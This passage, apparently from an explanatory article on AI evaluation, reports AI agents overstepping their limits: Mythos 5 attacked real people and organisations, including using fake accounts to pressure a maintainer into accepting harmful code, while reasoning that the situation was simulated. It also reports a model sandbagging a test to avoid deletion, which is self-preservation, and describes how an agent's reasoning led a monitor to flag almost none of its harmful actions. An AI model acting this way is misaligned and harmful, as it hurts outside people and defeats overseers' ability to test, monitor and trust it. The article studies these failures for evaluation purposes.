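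Even for Mythos 5, the stated belief that it was in a simulation explains less of its behaviour than it seems to. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the record after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown the same computer replies without the earlier history were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

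UK AISI also had an incident in July 2026, during tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer to accept harmful code.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other developers.

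### Errors in both directions

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that combined features of the incidents, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Opus 5 in 31 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The results could therefore overstate what these models would do to real people, but they could also indicate a real risk, because Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning when the people were real.

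According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI have a similar dispute about whether the newer models' lower rates came from improved training or from the models recognising the test.

Both errors follow from the same sum:

rate of bad behaviour = share of runs with suspicion × rate when suspicious + share without suspicion × rate when unsuspicious

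Suppose two agents each suspect a test in 80 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of real ones. The first behaves better when it suspects a test, and the second behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real. The first agent's two rates are Fable 5.2's from the shortcut experiment, and all the other figures are invented.

| Rate of bad behaviour | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| When it suspects a test | 7% | 40% |
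| When it doesn't | 34% | 2% |
| In the test as a whole | 12% | 32% |
| In real use | 33% | 4% |

The test ranks the first agent as safer, but the second is safer in real use. No fixed correction would repair this, because the test makes the first agent look safer than it is and the second look less safe than it is.

An agent that recognises a test can distort its ability scores in the same way. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing result to avoid deletion. If an agent did this while running a simulated business, its low total assets would look like poor planning.

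### More realistic tests and their limits

An obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool replies, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. This is difficult over a long run, where an agent has many chances to notice an inconsistency. Anthropic found that when a language model writes the messages attributed to people in its simulations, they can sound machine-written.

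Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk security tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls, live monitoring and revised test designs it introduced before resuming. Tighter controls protect outsiders, but they may also give an agent another sign that it is being tested.

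Evaluators can instead measure how much recognition matters. Cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is in a test, and criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but hardly anything about the effect of recognition. Evaluators could run the same year of a business simulation with and without a statement that it is a test. If the agents' prices, risks and ranking stayed the same, their suspicions would matter much less. The comparison would still miss an agent that had recognised the simulation without being told.

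Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible for safety tests, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* notes that some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. The recommendation is less suitable for a game whose rules allow ruthless play, because an agent that bankrupts a simulated rival by cutting prices may simply be pursuing the goal it was given.

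### Watching agents at work

Records of actual use avoid the problem of an artificial setting, and they can reveal events too rare to be likely to appear in a test. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found the first three incidents at the company. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A test of 1,000 similar runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such run.

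But someone has to recognise the bad behaviour in the records, and companies often leave that to another language model. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

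A low number of reported problems can therefore mean good behaviour or a poor monitor. Evaluators can estimate how many failures the monitor misses by planting known failures in a sample of records and counting how many it finds. If it finds half of them and reports 20 real failures, there are probably about 40 real failures in total, provided that the planted ones are as hard to spot.

Records of use are also a poor basis for comparing agents, because a company may give its best agent the hardest customers. Giving each agent the same record to continue removes that difference. Anthropic replayed the incident records up to the moment before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action.

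| Share of replays in which the model held back | Record of Mythos 5 | Record of the internal research model | Record of Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 20–41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 was among the most cautious models in one situation and among the least cautious in another, so a single replay would have given a misleading ranking. Anthropic also warns that each model was continuing another model's work, and only for one step. Continuing for more steps would require someone to invent the outside world's responses, which would make the replay a simulation.
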